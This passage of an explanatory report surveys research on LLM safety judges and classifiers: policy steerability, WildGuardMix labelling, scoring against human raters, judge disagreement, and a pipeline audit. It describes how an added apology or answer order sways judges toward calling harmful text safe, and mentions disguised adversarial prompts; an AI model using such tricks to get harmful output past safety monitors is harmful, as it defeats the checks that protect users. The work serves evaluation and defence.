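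The new names may not explain the whole improvement, because the neutral prompt also had a simpler layout, which could have helped. It listed which content belongs in each class, topic by topic, whereas the safety prompt had the judge assign a severity first and then convert it into a verdict.

The 15% target is also somewhat too high because it assumes that judges read every text as the human annotators did. Their scores of 66 to 78% under the base policy show that they often didn't. A judge that already labels a neutral question about self-harm unsafe has nothing to change under variant B. This mismatch affects the comparison between the two sets of names less, since the same judges read the same texts both times.

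### What the judges could learn from a prompt

The researchers used the ball-sports policy to test whether the judges were bad at following instructions. On 240 chatbot replies about sports and school subjects, most judges scored above 95%, although Llama Guard 4 and Nemotron did much worse. The researchers also applied it to MultilingualPrompts, where every item should count as safe because none mentions a ball sport. Most judges got this right too, but the Claude models, Nemotron and a small model called Tiny Aya wrongly flagged at least 15% of the items. So most judges can follow a strange rule, but they have more trouble with a rule that contradicts their training.

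Explaining unfamiliar words also helped the judges. When Alloula and colleagues added a short explanation of the new slang in NovelPrompts, the average F1 rose by 0.06. Irrelevant explanations made little difference. Such explanations could probably help a judge recognize coded insults like those in the invented dataset of 1,000 posts, where an innocent-looking word stands in for a slur. It may be harder to get the judge to apply a policy that allows such insults.

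Some judges were consistently easier to steer than others. GPT-5.2 was among the most steerable and Claude 4.5 Sonnet among the least, and judges that adapted well to variant A tended to adapt well to variant B (correlations of 0.55 to 0.65). Steerability had no consistent relation to accuracy, so a builder can't rely on a judge's benchmark score to predict whether it will follow an unusual policy.

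The study has other limits. Its main result comes from MultilingualPrompts, an internal dataset of Cohere, the AI company where most of the researchers work, so outsiders can't reproduce that result. NovelPrompts is public but small. The judges date from 2024 to early 2026, and stronger current models may follow policies better.

### Evidence that judges do read the policy

Verdicts changed much more in other experiments. In *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, Weng, Feng and Xie (2026) gave four smaller models records of AI agents' actions, with either a strict or a lenient policy. The two policies covered the same risks but set different thresholds, such as "any violation" and "clear and significant violations". Switching from strict to lenient changed 32 to 71% of verdicts, nearly all from unsafe to safe, which was the correct direction. The models also changed some verdicts when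 the researchers only reworded the policy.

The two studies contradict each other less than they appear to. Weng and colleagues deliberately drew half of their main sample from cases where people's strict and lenient labels differed. Such cases make up only about 10% of the full benchmark, so many verdicts would be expected to change. Their policies also only moved the threshold, whereas Variant A required judges to call all self-harm content safe, which contradicts safety training much more directly than a request to overlook minor violations.

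The Bluesky experiment also shows that policy text has some effect. When Majumdar and colleagues gave models only a short definition of each label, the models flagged far more posts than people did. Adding detailed rules and exceptions roughly halved the flagging rate and raised F1 by up to 25%. But 95 to 96% of each model's verdicts stayed the same, and Bluesky's policy resembles those of other platforms, so applying it required little departure from what the models had already learned.

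A builder with a fairly ordinary policy can thus expect a judge to use the policy's details. Problems are most likely where the policy departs from common practice, which is also where the builder most needs the judge to apply the policy as written.

### Judges built to take a custom policy

Several newer guard models take a policy as input and were trained on many different policies. Their builders often reuse the same text with different questions that have opposite answers. *Shieldstral*'s builders asked in one training example whether a threat of violence encouraged violence ("yes"), and in another whether the same threat fell under a neighbouring category ("no"). A model can't get both right just by learning that the text is "unsafe", so its answer has to depend on the question.

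Feng, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *AdaGuard*, did something similar with records of agents' actions, changing either the policy or the record and keeping the other the same. They compared their model with others on two test sets, each about half violations, so guessing scores about 50%.

| Model | AdaptiveSafety | DynaBench |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard 4B, fixed categories | 59.0% | 51.6% |
| YuFeng-XGuard 8B, adjustable categories | 57.3% | 50.1% |
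| DynaGuard 8B, user-defined policies | 64.1% | 80.1% |
| AdaGuard 4B, user-defined policies | 89.3% | 71.8% |

AdaGuard started as a copy of Qwen3Guard, so training on varied policies can evidently make a rigid guard model much more flexible. But each of the two better models did best on the test set its own builders made. AdaGuard's 71.8% and DynaGuard's 64.1% are better guides to how each would handle other people's policies. YuFeng-XGuard did no better than the fixed model, although its builders had also designed it to accept new definitions of risk.

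*SafePyramid* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) is a harder test. Judges read a conversation and a policy of 16 to 33 rules on average, and had to name exactly the rules that the conversation broke, usually about six. At the first level, each rule can be applied on its own. The second level adds exceptions and conditions, and the third rewrites the policy in an invented vocabulary. Some guard models can only output yes or no, so the researchers also ran a version in which judges considered one rule at a time.

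| Judge | Rules shown | Separate rules | With exceptions | Invented vocabulary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | all at once | 54.0% | 35.3% | 12.9% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | all at once | 38.6% | 2.0% | 0.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | one at a time | 47.8% | 51.5% | 12.1% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | one at a time | 46.5% | 42.3% | 8.0% |
| DynaGuard 8B | one at a time | 6.5% | 0.0% | 0.1% |

The guard models built for custom policies did worse than the general-purpose GPT-5.5, especially when they had to apply a whole policy with exceptions. Asking about one rule at a time removed most of gpt-oss-safeguard's disadvantage, so builders who use it as a labeller should probably split their policies into single rules. The scores are low partly because one missed rule makes the whole answer wrong. Three language models also supplied the correct answers by majority vote, and experts who reviewed a sample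 agreed with more than 90% of them.

On Bluesky posts, guard models also did worse than the general models they came from. On the random sample, Llama Guard 4 scored an F1 of 0.14 with its own categories and 0.24 with Bluesky's policy, compared with 0.44 for the general-purpose Llama 4. Shieldstral caught nearly all the harmful posts but flagged 34% of the sample, while the researchers had judged 2.7% of it harmful. Its labels would therefore have made harm look about 13 times as common.

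### How WildGuardMix got its labels

Other models assigned many of the labels in WildGuardMix, a widely used dataset that was used to train the WildGuard guard model. *WildGuard* (Rao, Han and colleagues, 2024) describes 86,759 training items. Some are single prompts and others are prompts with replies, with separate labels for prompt harm, reply harm and refusal.

| Source | Items | Main source of the labels |
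|---|---|---|
| Prompts and replies written by models | 75,380 | The intended label, with GPT-4 checks on replies |
| Real users' prompts to chatbots | 1,888 | OpenAI's Moderation API |
| Prompts that people wrote for earlier datasets | 9,491 | The earlier datasets |

About 87% of the items are synthetic. The builders generated harmful and harmless prompts, then rewrote some of each as adversarial prompts, which disguise a request to make it harder to recognise. They had other models write replies, instructing them either to help or to refuse. Each item therefore started with an intended label. GPT-4 then labelled the items that had replies, and the builders recategorised those where its label didn't match the intended one.

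To check GPT-4's labels, Rao and colleagues had people label a sample of 500 items. GPT-4 matched the majority vote on 92% of the labels for harmful prompts, 82% for harmful replies and 95% for refusals. The researchers took this as confirmation that its labels were good, and 82% is respectable for a question on which people often disagree. But the agreement rate doesn't show how many of the other 18% GPT-4 wrongly flagged and how many it wrongly cleared. The share of replies labeled harmful would be about right if those two numbers were similar, but off by almost 18 percentage points if nearly all the errors were of one kind.

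The labels on real users' prompts, which came from the Moderation API, are more doubtful. In the builders' tests, the API missed most of the prompts that people had called harmful. Its F1 score for finding harmful prompts was 12.1 out of 100 on the builders' test set and 25.4 on a public set of real users' prompts. These labels cover only about 2% of the training items, but the prompts are among the few in the dataset that real users wrote.

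People labelled the test set, WildGuardTest. Three annotators judged each of 1,725 prompts with replies, and their kappa was 0.55 for harmful prompts, 0.50 for harmful replies and 0.72 for refusals. The builders used majority vote and removed items on which no two annotators agreed, such as when one answered "harmful", another "harmless" and the third "unsure". This agreement filter is mild because it keeps every 2–1 split.

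Finally, the builders ran GPT-4 on the test set and manually checked the items where it disagreed with the human label. This is a sensible way to find mistakes without checking every item, but it can only move labels toward GPT-4's answers. Suppose that GPT-4 disagrees with the human label on 120 of 1,000 items, and that reviewers side with GPT-4 on 40 of them. GPT-4's measured accuracy rises from 88% to 92% without any change in the model. If GPT-4 and the annotators made the same mistake on another 40 items, nobody checks those. Reviewing a random sample of the items they agreed on would have shown how common such shared mistakes were.

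### Relabelling the hard prompts

*Paved with True Intents* provides independent labels for some of WildGuardMix's prompts. Its dataset, AIMS, contains 1,275 English prompts from the WildGuardMix training data that six university students relabelled by hand. The students used WildGuard's list of harm categories but couldn't see the original labels. They rated each prompt on a four-point scale from "Completely Safe" to "Completely Harmful", and the researchers reduced the ratings to safe or harmful.

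The students' labels matched the original ones on only about 72% of the prompts. Of all the prompts, 15.2% changed from safe to harmful and 12.3% changed from harmful to safe. These changes largely cancelled out, so the overall share of harmful prompts rose by about three percentage points.

The researchers chose prompts that were hard to classify, so the 72% figure does not describe WildGuardMix as a whole. They trained three small classifiers on a tenth of the data, ran them on the rest, and kept prompts whose average predicted probability of harm was between 0.35 and 0.65. (An appendix describes these as prompts that a strong guard model got wrong, but the detailed account of the selection mentions only uncertainty.) For prompts in general, the 92% match in the WildGuard builders' own audit is probably a better guide.

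Not all the mismatches are errors in the original labels. If two students each used the two labels about equally often, their kappa of 0.55 would mean they agreed on about 78% of prompts. On prompts this hard, the original labels differed from a student's labels only slightly more often than another student's labels would have.

The label changed from safe to harmful for 18.7% of adversarial prompts and 7.0% of the others. Adversarial prompts made up 70% of the sample, so they accounted for most of these changes. The paper describes the two percentages as shares of the prompts originally labelled safe, but they fit the overall figure of 15.2% only if they are shares of *all* adversarial prompts and all others. The rates among prompts originally labelled safe must therefore be higher.

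The researchers suggest that disguises mislead automated labellers more than they mislead people. That is plausible, but the way WildGuardMix was built allows another explanation. Its "safe" adversarial prompts began as harmless requests, which the builders rewrote with the tricks people use to disguise harmful ones. Some students may have reacted to the suspicious wording, or the rewriting may have changed the request itself. Deciding between these explanations would mean comparing each prompt with the request it came from.

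### How a classifier inherits the boundary

A classifier trained on an LLM judge's labels learns to predict how likely the *judge* is to label a text harmful. With enough data, random errors in the labels tend to average out, but the classifier can learn the judge's consistent departures from the policy as easily as any other pattern.

WildGuard's scores fit this account. On WildGuardTest, its F1 was 88.9 for harmful prompts and 75.4 for harmful replies, compared with 87.9 and 77.3 for GPT-4. WildGuard performed about as well as GPT-4, a much larger model that had checked much of its training data. But GPT-4 also helped check the test labels, so these scores would partly hide any mistakes the two models share.

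Suppose the builder of the 1,000-post dataset settles the dispute over coded insults by adding a sentence to the policy that allows them. Human raters would then label all 200 such posts harmless. An LLM judge trained to treat them as harmful would change only a third of its verdicts, roughly the proportion that Alloula and colleagues found, so it would label 67 harmless and 133 harmful. The effect on the dataset depends on how the builder uses the judge.

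| Who decides the labels | Coded insults labelled harmful | Coded insults labelled harmless | Coded insults dropped | Prevalence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0 | 200 | 0 | 10% |
| The judge | 133 | 67 | 0 | 23.3% |
| People, but the builder drops items when the judge disagrees | 0 | 67 | 133 | 11.5% |
| People, who review items when the judge disagrees and keep to the policy | 0 | 200 | 0 | 10% |

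The judge's errors do the most damage when it assigns the labels. If a classifier can recognise coded insults but can't tell which ones the judge would label harmless, it learns to assign each one a harm probability of about 0.67. At the usual threshold of 0.5, it flags all 200, including the third that the judge labelled correctly, as if the builder had never changed the policy.

Filtering with the judge is less harmful here, because the 67 coded insults that remain all have the correct label. Review is safest, but only if the reviewers still apply the policy when the judge disagrees with them.

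Searching for prompts that a classifier scores as borderline, as the AIMS researchers did, would not reliably expose an inherited boundary. The coded insults have a probability of 0.67, just outside the researchers' range of 0.35 to 0.65. If the new sentence had not changed the judge's labels at all, the classifier would give the insults a probability close to 1, and the search would miss them.

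## Testing judges and classifiers against human labels

A builder can check whether a judge or classifier has moved away from the written policy by comparing its verdicts with human labels. But if the test items went through the same quality filters as the training data, the comparison will miss whatever those filters changed.

### When the test set shares the filters

In the last version of the 1,000-post dataset, the policy allows coded insults, but an LLM judge labels 133 of the 200 coded insults as harmful. A classifier trained on the judge's labels flags all 200. The builder could compare this classifier with another that follows the policy and flags only the 100 open insults, scoring both on new posts of the same kinds, first with the judge's labels and then with labels from people who apply the policy correctly.

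| Classifier | F1 with the judge's labels | F1 with people's labels |
|---|---|---|
| Flags all insults | 0.87 | 0.50 |
| Flags only open insults | 0.60 | 1.00 |

When the two classifiers were scored against the judge's labels, the wrong one ranked first. Scoring them on Docta's cleaned test sets risked the same error. A filter that drops items hides its effect differently, by removing the posts on which the two classifiers would disagree.

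The builder can't correct for this by estimating how many test labels are wrong. Resnick, Kong and colleagues (2021) explain why in *Principled Evaluation with Human Labels*. Suppose 10 of 100 test labels are wrong. A perfect classifier scores 90%, but so does one that repeats all 10 errors and makes 10 more of its own, although its true accuracy is 80%. To tell them apart, the builder has to know how the classifier's errors relate to the errors in the labels. Some corrections assume that the two are unrelated, which is false when the same judge or filter shaped both.

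A sound test therefore starts with items from before the filtering and has people label them under the written policy. The builder still has to decide which items to include, whose labels to treat as correct, and how to measure agreement.

### Choosing the test items

A random sample shows how a judge would perform in ordinary use, but it may contain very few harmful examples. At the 2.7% rate that researchers found on Bluesky, 500 random posts would include only 13 or 14 harmful ones, too few to tell a good judge from a mediocre one.

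A builder can add suspicious or disputed items to a test set, but the overall score then depends on their share of the set, as the gap between unanimous and disputed tweets in OffensEval showed. Suppose a judge is right on 95% of clear items and 65% of disputed ones. It scores 80% on a test set that is half disputed, but about 91% in use if only 12% of real items are disputed. This is another reason to report the scores for clear and disputed items separately.

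### Scoring against the majority or against each rater

Builders usually have several raters label each test item and treat the majority label as correct. Resnick and colleagues recommend scoring the classifier against each rater separately and averaging the results. This can change which classifier scores best.

Before the builder settled the policy on coded insults, all five raters agreed on 800 of the 1,000 posts and split 3–2 for "harmless" on the other 200, which were the coded insults. One classifier matches the majority vote except that it misses 40 open insults. Another matches the majority vote except that it flags 60 coded insults.

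| Classifier's departures from the majority | Accuracy against the majority | Average accuracy against each rater |
|---|---|---|
| Misses 40 open insults | 96.0% | 88.0% |
| Flags 60 coded insults | 94.0% | 90.8% |

Scoring a judge or classifier against the majority label gives every disagreement the same weight. The weights differ if it is scored against each rater's label, because missing an open insult contradicts all five raters, while flagging a coded insult contradicts three and agrees with two.

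Resnick and colleagues recommend scoring a judge or classifier against each rater unless every item has one correct label and a mistake does equal harm on obvious and borderline items. If both conditions hold, they recommend scoring against the correct labels themselves, as a hospital can when a biopsy confirms a tumour. They prove that when the correct labels are unavailable, no fixed number of raters guarantees the right score. A single rater can even rank two classifiers correctly when the majority vote of three raters would reverse the order.

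The advice probably applies to most safety classifiers, even though a company may believe its policy gives one correct answer for every post, because letting an obvious threat through usually does more damage than misjudging a borderline joke. The main drawback is that following it means treating every label as a valid judgment, even when the rater misread the policy.

Because raters disagree, even a classifier that always followed the majority would score only 92% in this example. Resnick and colleagues therefore compare a classifier with human panels of different sizes, and define its "rater equivalence" as the size of the smallest panel whose combined judgment scores as well. In the example, one rater agrees with another on 88% of posts on average, so the classifier that misses 40 open insults has a rater equivalence of about one. The builder needs a good rule for combining the panel's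 votes, since a poor one lowers the panel's score and so makes the classifier look better.

### Disagreement deconvolution

Raters also contradict themselves, so in 2021 Gordon and colleagues introduced the disagreement deconvolution, which scores a classifier against raters' stable opinions. They call these "primary labels", meaning the label each person would give most often if they labelled the same item many times. When raters answered some questions more than once, the researchers use the changes in their answers to estimate how often a recorded label differs from the primary one. Otherwise, they approximate this from patterns in the table of raters and items.

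A simplified calculation shows the idea. With two possible labels, a rater who departs from their primary label with probability p gives the same answer twice with probability

(1 − p)² + p²

The raters whom Abercrombie and colleagues tested repeated their answers 74.5% of the time, which gives p = 0.15. If a share s of raters have "harmful" as their primary label, the share who vote "harmful" on a given day is

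s(1 − p) + (1 − s)p = 0.15 + 0.7s

When 20% of a large pool votes "harmful", s is about 7%, so most of those votes are slips. When 40% votes "harmful", s is about 36%, and most of the disagreement is real.

The fall from 0.95 to 0.73 on toxic comments came from disagreement among the raters, not from a weak classifier. Gordon and colleagues calculated that even a classifier that predicted every merged label perfectly would score only 0.73 against the primary labels. The much stronger language models released since 2021 therefore can't raise this limit on the same data. For tasks such as recognising objects in photographs, the adjustment made little difference.

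Gordon and colleagues suggest estimating this limit before paying for a full dataset. They warn that the method can fail if builders resolve too much disagreement during labelling. For example, when raters must discuss a post until they agree, the recorded votes no longer show who originally disagreed.

Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI) counts misunderstanding as part of the noise that the method filters out. But like the consistency checks on raters, the method can't detect someone who misreads the policy the same way every time.

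*How Accurate Does It Feel?* (2023), a study of how people perceive classifiers' mistakes, presents the deconvolution as a way to bring any standard measure closer to users' experience. Gordon and colleagues went on to develop jury learning. Work on LLM judges has since added a source of variation that the deconvolution doesn't cover.

### One answer or every reasonable answer

A careful, consistent rater may find two answers reasonable. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, call this "rating indeterminacy". Most rating forms use forced choice, which allows only one answer. The alternative is a response set, in which the rater ticks every answer they find reasonable.

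If raters can tick every answer they find reasonable, their response set can be "toxic", "not toxic" or both. Forced choice makes raters who would tick both pick one, and the votes alone can't show how often this happened. A builder can fix the form by adding a "maybe" option and telling raters to use it whenever both answers seem reasonable.

An earlier version of the paper, *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (2025), illustrates how forced choice can favour the wrong judge. Its example, below, uses a single item with the options "toxic" and "not toxic". The judges' percentages show how often each judge gives each answer when asked repeatedly.

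| | Only "toxic" is reasonable | Only "not toxic" is reasonable | Both are reasonable | Choice when both are reasonable | Forced choices for "toxic" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 40% | 50% | 10% | not toxic | 40% |
| Judge 1 | 0% | 60% | 40% | toxic | 40% |
| Judge 2 | 40% | 50% | 10% | toxic | 50% |

Judge 2 marks the same labels as reasonable for the item as people do, but when it must choose between reasonable labels, it favors the opposite one. Judge 1 never marks "toxic" as the only reasonable label, yet its forced choices match people's perfectly, so a builder who compares forced choices would pick Judge 1.

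The final version of the study covers 11 rating tasks and nine language models. Judges selected using forced-choice ratings performed up to 31% worse than those selected using response sets.

The earlier version also reports simulations with 50 artificial judges. Collecting three human ratings per item instead of one improved the choice of judge more than changing the agreement measure did. One rating per item on a form that covered every case, such as one with a "maybe" option, worked as well as three ratings on a form that didn't. Rater errors had less effect on which judge came first, but they could distort estimates of how common toxicity was if the errors were mostly in one direction.

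### The toxicity case study

Guerdan and colleagues tested five judges on 200 real comments from Civil Comments, taken in equal numbers from five levels of toxicity votes between 10% and 50%. The judges were Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Mistral Small, Mistral Large, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o Mini. A comment counted as toxic if at least half of the raters would include "toxic" in their response set. Each judge's main score was decision consistency, the share of comments that the judge and the raters placed on the same side of that cut-off.

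Civil Comments has only forced choices, so the researchers had to assume what the response sets would have been. They assumed that raters who chose "toxic" or "very toxic" found no other answer reasonable. They used β for the probability that a rater who answered "not toxic" or "hard to say" would also have accepted "toxic". They varied β, but each value applied to all comments and raters.

| Assumed β | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, consistency | Mistral Small, consistency |
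|---|---|---|
| 0 | 61% | 6% |
| 0.1 | 66% | 26% |
| 0.2 | 68% | 52% |
| 0.3 | 55% | 84% |
| 0.4 | 42% | 100% |

The usual measure, the hit rate, is the share of items on which the judge's answer matches the most common human answer. Sonnet had the highest hit rate at every value of β, because changing β doesn't change anyone's forced choice. Sonnet was also the most consistent judge up to β = 0.2, but at 0.3 its consistency was about a third lower than Mistral Small's.

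Other measures led to different choices of judge from the same data. At β = 0, Mistral Small ranked best by mean squared error, calculated on response sets, although it agreed with people on only 6% of comments. Under Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another, the best judge was either Sonnet or Mistral Small, depending on which set was the reference. The researchers recommend Jensen–Shannon divergence, a related measure that gives the same result in both directions.

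Mistral Small's rise to 100% is weak evidence of good judgment because it depends on the assumption about which comments count as toxic. At β = 0, about 160 of the 200 comments fall below the cut-off, and Mistral Small's judgments differed from people's on 94% of the whole sample. It must therefore have accepted "toxic" for nearly every comment. As β rises, more comments count as toxic, until all of its judgments count as correct.

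The same arithmetic explains why Guerdan and colleagues conclude that forced choice underestimates toxicity. If a share x of raters chose "toxic" and the rest chose "not toxic" or "hard to say", the share who would accept "toxic" is

x + β(1 − x)

The adjusted share of votes for "toxic" can't be lower than the original share, x. When β is 0.05, a comment with 48% of votes for "toxic" reaches 50.6%, which crosses the cut-off. Raising β from 0 to 0.05 doubled the number of comments labelled toxic in the sample. But the researchers deliberately chose many comments with close to half their votes for "toxic", so the doubling is not an estimate for ordinary comments.

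Calling the lower, forced-choice figure an underestimate also assumes that a comment is toxic whenever half of people would accept that label. In the 50.6% example, at least 52% of raters would also accept "not toxic". A builder who wanted to remove only comments that most people consider clearly toxic could defend the lower figure.

Nobody asked the original raters for their response sets, so the true β is unknown. The researchers argued that 0.3 is plausible by calculating β from the judges' own answers. It was 0.44 for Mistral Small and 0.32 for Sonnet, but between 0.04 and 0.11 for the other three. People may answer differently from language models. The case study shows that the choice of judge can depend on β, which a builder could measure by collecting response sets from people for a few hundred items.

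### Disagreement between judges

A builder without human labels might compare several judges with one another. Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, did this for two areas of harm. The first had 300 queries that asked for advice in regulated fields such as finance, or for automated decisions about people. The second had 56 queries about violence, self-harm, crime and similar subjects. GPT-4o Mini wrote the replies, and Google Translate put the queries and replies into French, Arabic, Farsi, Hindi and Telugu.

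Six judges labeled the queries safe, dual-use or unsafe. These are their verdicts on the English advice and decision queries, with the unsafe share calculated as the remainder.

| Judge | Safe | Dual-use | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 12.7% | 58.8% | 28.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 45.5% | 25.1% | 29.4% |
| GPT-4o Mini | 67.9% | 29.4% | 2.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 73.2% | 13.8% | 13.0% |
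| Command A | 75.3% | 23.7% | 1.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 80.9% | 16.2% | 2.9% |

The share of queries that judges called safe ranges from 12.7% to 80.9%, partly because Gemma put most queries in the middle category, "dual-use". The unsafe share also varies widely, from 1% to 29%. If a builder needed only two labels, how they counted "dual-use" queries would matter as much as which judge they chose. Gemma would label 28.5% of queries harmful if "dual-use" counted as safe, and 87.3% if it counted as unsafe. The judges' results were much closer on the violence queries, where none called more than 7.1% safe.

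The judges also rated the replies for safety. On the English advice replies, pairs of judges agreed 74% of the time, but alpha was −0.04, slightly worse than chance. Haiku labeled most of these replies unsafe on the grounds that a language model should not give such advice, while the other judges labeled fewer of them unsafe. On the violence replies, pairs agreed 92% of the time and alpha was 0.60.

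### What 98.7% agreement can hide

Vishnubhotla and colleagues also checked whether each judge gave the same verdict on a reply in all six languages. Two of the judges had these results when rating the safety of the advice replies.

| Judge | Verdicts that matched across languages | Alpha |
|---|---|---|
| Command A | 98.7% | 0.09 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 80.0% | 0.58 |

Command A looks far more reliable by percent agreement and far less reliable by alpha. Alpha is 1 minus the ratio of observed to expected disagreement, so we can use the two figures to estimate roughly how often a judge used each label. Command A's observed disagreement was 0.0133, so its expected disagreement must have been about 0.0146. That corresponds to about 0.7% "unsafe" verdicts, or 13 out of 1,800. When Command A labeled a reply "unsafe" in one language, it gave the same verdict in another language only about one time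 in ten. Nearly all of its 98.7% agreement comes from replies it labeled "safe" in more than one language.

By the same calculation, Haiku called about 61% of the replies unsafe and repeated that verdict in another language about 84% of the time. Its verdicts changed more often overall, but its "unsafe" verdicts were much more likely to stay the same in another language.

Alpha, like kappa, depends heavily on how common each label is, so a low alpha does not always mean the judge is bad. Suppose a judge calls two of 300 replies unsafe in all six languages and the rest safe. Alpha is 1. If the judge instead calls each of those two replies safe in one language, 99.8% of comparisons still match, but alpha falls to 0.80. With 150 safe and 150 unsafe replies, the same two changes would lower alpha only to 0.996. If a judge gives every reply the same verdict, as GPT-4o Mini did here, alpha can't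 be calculated. A builder should therefore report how many times the judge used the rare label and how often it repeated that label across languages, alongside both measures of agreement.

The study has no human safety labels, so it measures consistency rather than accuracy. Some inconsistency may come from translations that changed a reply's meaning. In another test, GPT-4o Mini rewrote the English advice replies, making some more cautious and others more enthusiastic. A judge could reasonably rate cautious financial advice as safer, so not every changed verdict on the rewritten replies was a mistake.

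### How wording changes a verdict

To isolate the effects of wording, Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025), in *Safer or Luckier?*, made changes that should not affect safety. Specialists in safety labelling wrote 576 prompts about misinformation, child sexual abuse, self-harm, toxicity and sexual content, and various language models answered them. The researchers arranged the answers into 2,303 pairs and asked 11 judges, including versions of GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3, which answer in each pair was safer or whether the two were tied.

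The first test paired each answer with an edited copy, for instance one with an apology added at the start and the harmful text left in place. The correct verdict was a tie. The score is the share of pairs in which the judge chose the edited copy minus the share in which it chose the original, so 0 means no bias. The second test resembled ordinary use, comparing answers from two different models. The researchers edited all the answers from one model and measured how much that model's share of wins changed.

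| Change | Identical answers: lowest and highest score | Different answers: lowest and highest change |
|---|---|---|
| Apology at the start | −49 to 97 | −8 to 15 |
| Invented source | −48 to 2 | −8 to 0 |
| Longer wording, same meaning | −25 to 8 | −2 to 0 |
| Closing offer of more help | −17 to 10 | −1 to 2 |
| Order of the two answers | −36 to 64 | −29 to 18 |

All figures are in percentage points, and each range shows the lowest and highest values among the judges. For answer order, a positive number means the judge favoured the first answer.

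The apology had the largest effect when the two answers were otherwise identical. GPT-4 Turbo scored 97, meaning it almost always called the apologetic copy safer. Nine of the 11 judges favoured the apology, one was almost unaffected, and one, Command R, preferred answers without it. The effect was smaller when the answers came from different models, but it still reached 15 points for GPT-4 Turbo, enough to turn a tie between two chatbots into a clear win.

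Length mattered much less than many researchers had expected. Some judges marked down the longer of two otherwise identical answers, but when the answers themselves differed, length moved no judge's results by more than about 2 points. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant point out that the longer answers in earlier studies often contained more information, while theirs kept the meaning the same. Most judges rated answers with invented sources as slightly less safe.

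Judges that agreed more with people were not reliably better at resisting these effects. The judges matched the majority of three human raters on 62 to 71% of pairs, and larger models generally matched more often than smaller ones from the same family. But GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o, both large models, were among the most easily swayed by an apology. If most safe answers in a human-labelled test set begin with "I'm sorry", a judge can score well just by looking for those words. The raters had detailed training that the judges didn't receive, which may have lowered agreement.

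Some judges changed verdicts without any change in wording. When the researchers repeated the test at the setting that should make a model's output most predictable, GPT-4 Turbo changed 5.7% of its verdicts, Llama 3 70B 4.2% and GPT-4o 3.1%. The changes mostly cancelled out, so each chatbot's share of wins moved by less than 1 point. This doesn't help a builder who uses a judge to label individual items, because each changed verdict changes a label.

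### What a panel of judges can fix

Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant tested whether majority votes among several judges would be more reliable. One panel contained the larger model from each family, and another contained the smaller ones. They picked Command R Plus, Claude 3 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B for a third panel, partly because Sonnet favoured the second answer about as strongly as Llama favoured the first.

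All three panels agreed with people about as well as the best single judges, or better. The third panel was the least affected by wording and order, but it was still sensitive to order and to apologies. It favoured apologies because Sonnet and Llama both strongly preferred apologetic copies and could outvote Command R Plus. A majority vote can cancel opposite biases but not one that most members share. The researchers also chose the panel using results from the same tests on which they then scored it, so it might do less well on new data.

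These judges date from 2023 and 2024, and newer ones may be harder to sway. The experiment compared only pairs of answers, so it doesn't show how often an apology would change a verdict on a single reply. A builder could measure that by adding an apology to replies that people have labelled harmful and counting how many the judge then classifies as safe. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant suggest asking judges narrower questions, such as whether an answer contains misinformation, instead of which answer is safer, but did not test whether this helps.

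## Auditing a pipeline for a changed definition of harm

Comparing a classifier's labels with human labels can show that the classifier departs from the written policy, but not which step in the pipeline caused this. To find that step, a builder has to follow the same texts through every filter and check what each filter removed or changed.

### The steps in order

1. Before any filter runs, set aside a random sample of the source texts and have several raters label it under the written policy. Nobody trains on this sample or cleans it.
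2. Keep every removed text, rater and vote, and record which filter removed it and why.
3. After each filter, count the losses by type of harm, by group mentioned and by how the votes split.
4. Draw a random sample of the texts that each filter removed, mix in some that it kept, and have people label them all under the written policy without knowing which are which. Let them answer "the policy doesn't say".
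5. Train the classifier on the output of the full pipeline, then again with each filter switched off, and compare the predictions on the untouched sample.
6. Change one sentence of the policy, repeat the labelling on part of the sample, and check that the right labels change.

The sample in step 1 has to be random because a classifier would leave out the content it fails to detect. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (2025), the proceedings of a meeting on openness and AI safety, points out that a classifier that misses some content in a live product will also miss it in training data. If harm is rare, the builder can add a second sample with quotas for rare kinds of text. *TSHA* (2026), a benchmark about hazards in images and videos, used quotas in its quality checks so that common sources wouldn't crowd out rare ones.

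The counts in step 3 are necessary because the total a filter removed is a poor guide to what it removed. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) compares two filters that each removed 20% of Tulu 3, a public collection of training data for chatbots. One filter used gradients, which measure how a training example would change the model, and the other used an LLM judge. These are the shares each filter removed from five parts of the collection.

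| Part of Tulu 3 | Gradient filter | LLM judge |
|---|---|---|
| WildGuardMix (safety) | 41.0% | 44.3% |
| WildJailbreak (safety) | 39.4% | 32.8% |
| No Robots (general instructions) | 31.9% | 20.2% |
| WildChat (real users' chats) | 18.7% | 28.2% |
| NuminaMath (mathematics) | 7.9% | 15.4% |

Both filters removed examples from WildGuardMix at about twice the rate for the whole collection. Whether that was right depends on what the removed examples contained, so in step 4 people read some of them.

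Removing a filter in step 5 also changes the amount of training data. To account for this, a builder can train one more model on the unfiltered data after removing as many texts at random as the filter did. Training each version several times would show how much the predictions vary by chance.

### What studies have tested

Researchers have tried most of these steps separately, but none of the studies behind the sequence ran all six on one safety dataset, so the sequence as a whole is reasoned advice. The clearest precedent for step 4 comes from outside safety. *ATCCaps* (2026), which describes a dataset of air-traffic radio speech, inspected 25 removed recordings for each reason for removal.

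| Step | Closest test | Still reasoned advice |
|---|---|---|
| Untouched sample | Majumdar and colleagues labelled random Bluesky posts to test judges | Using such a sample to compare filters |
| Keeping what was removed | Fleisig and colleagues analysed the answers of rejected raters | Keeping a record for every filter |
| Counting losses | Dodge and colleagues compared C4 with and without its word list | Counting by vote split |
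| Relabelling removals | Dodge and colleagues read 50 removed documents, and *ATCCaps* covers 25 per reason | Relabelling under a written safety policy |
| Training with and without a filter | Longpre and colleagues did this for pretraining filters, Leonardelli and colleagues for disputed tweets | Testing every filter in one pipeline |
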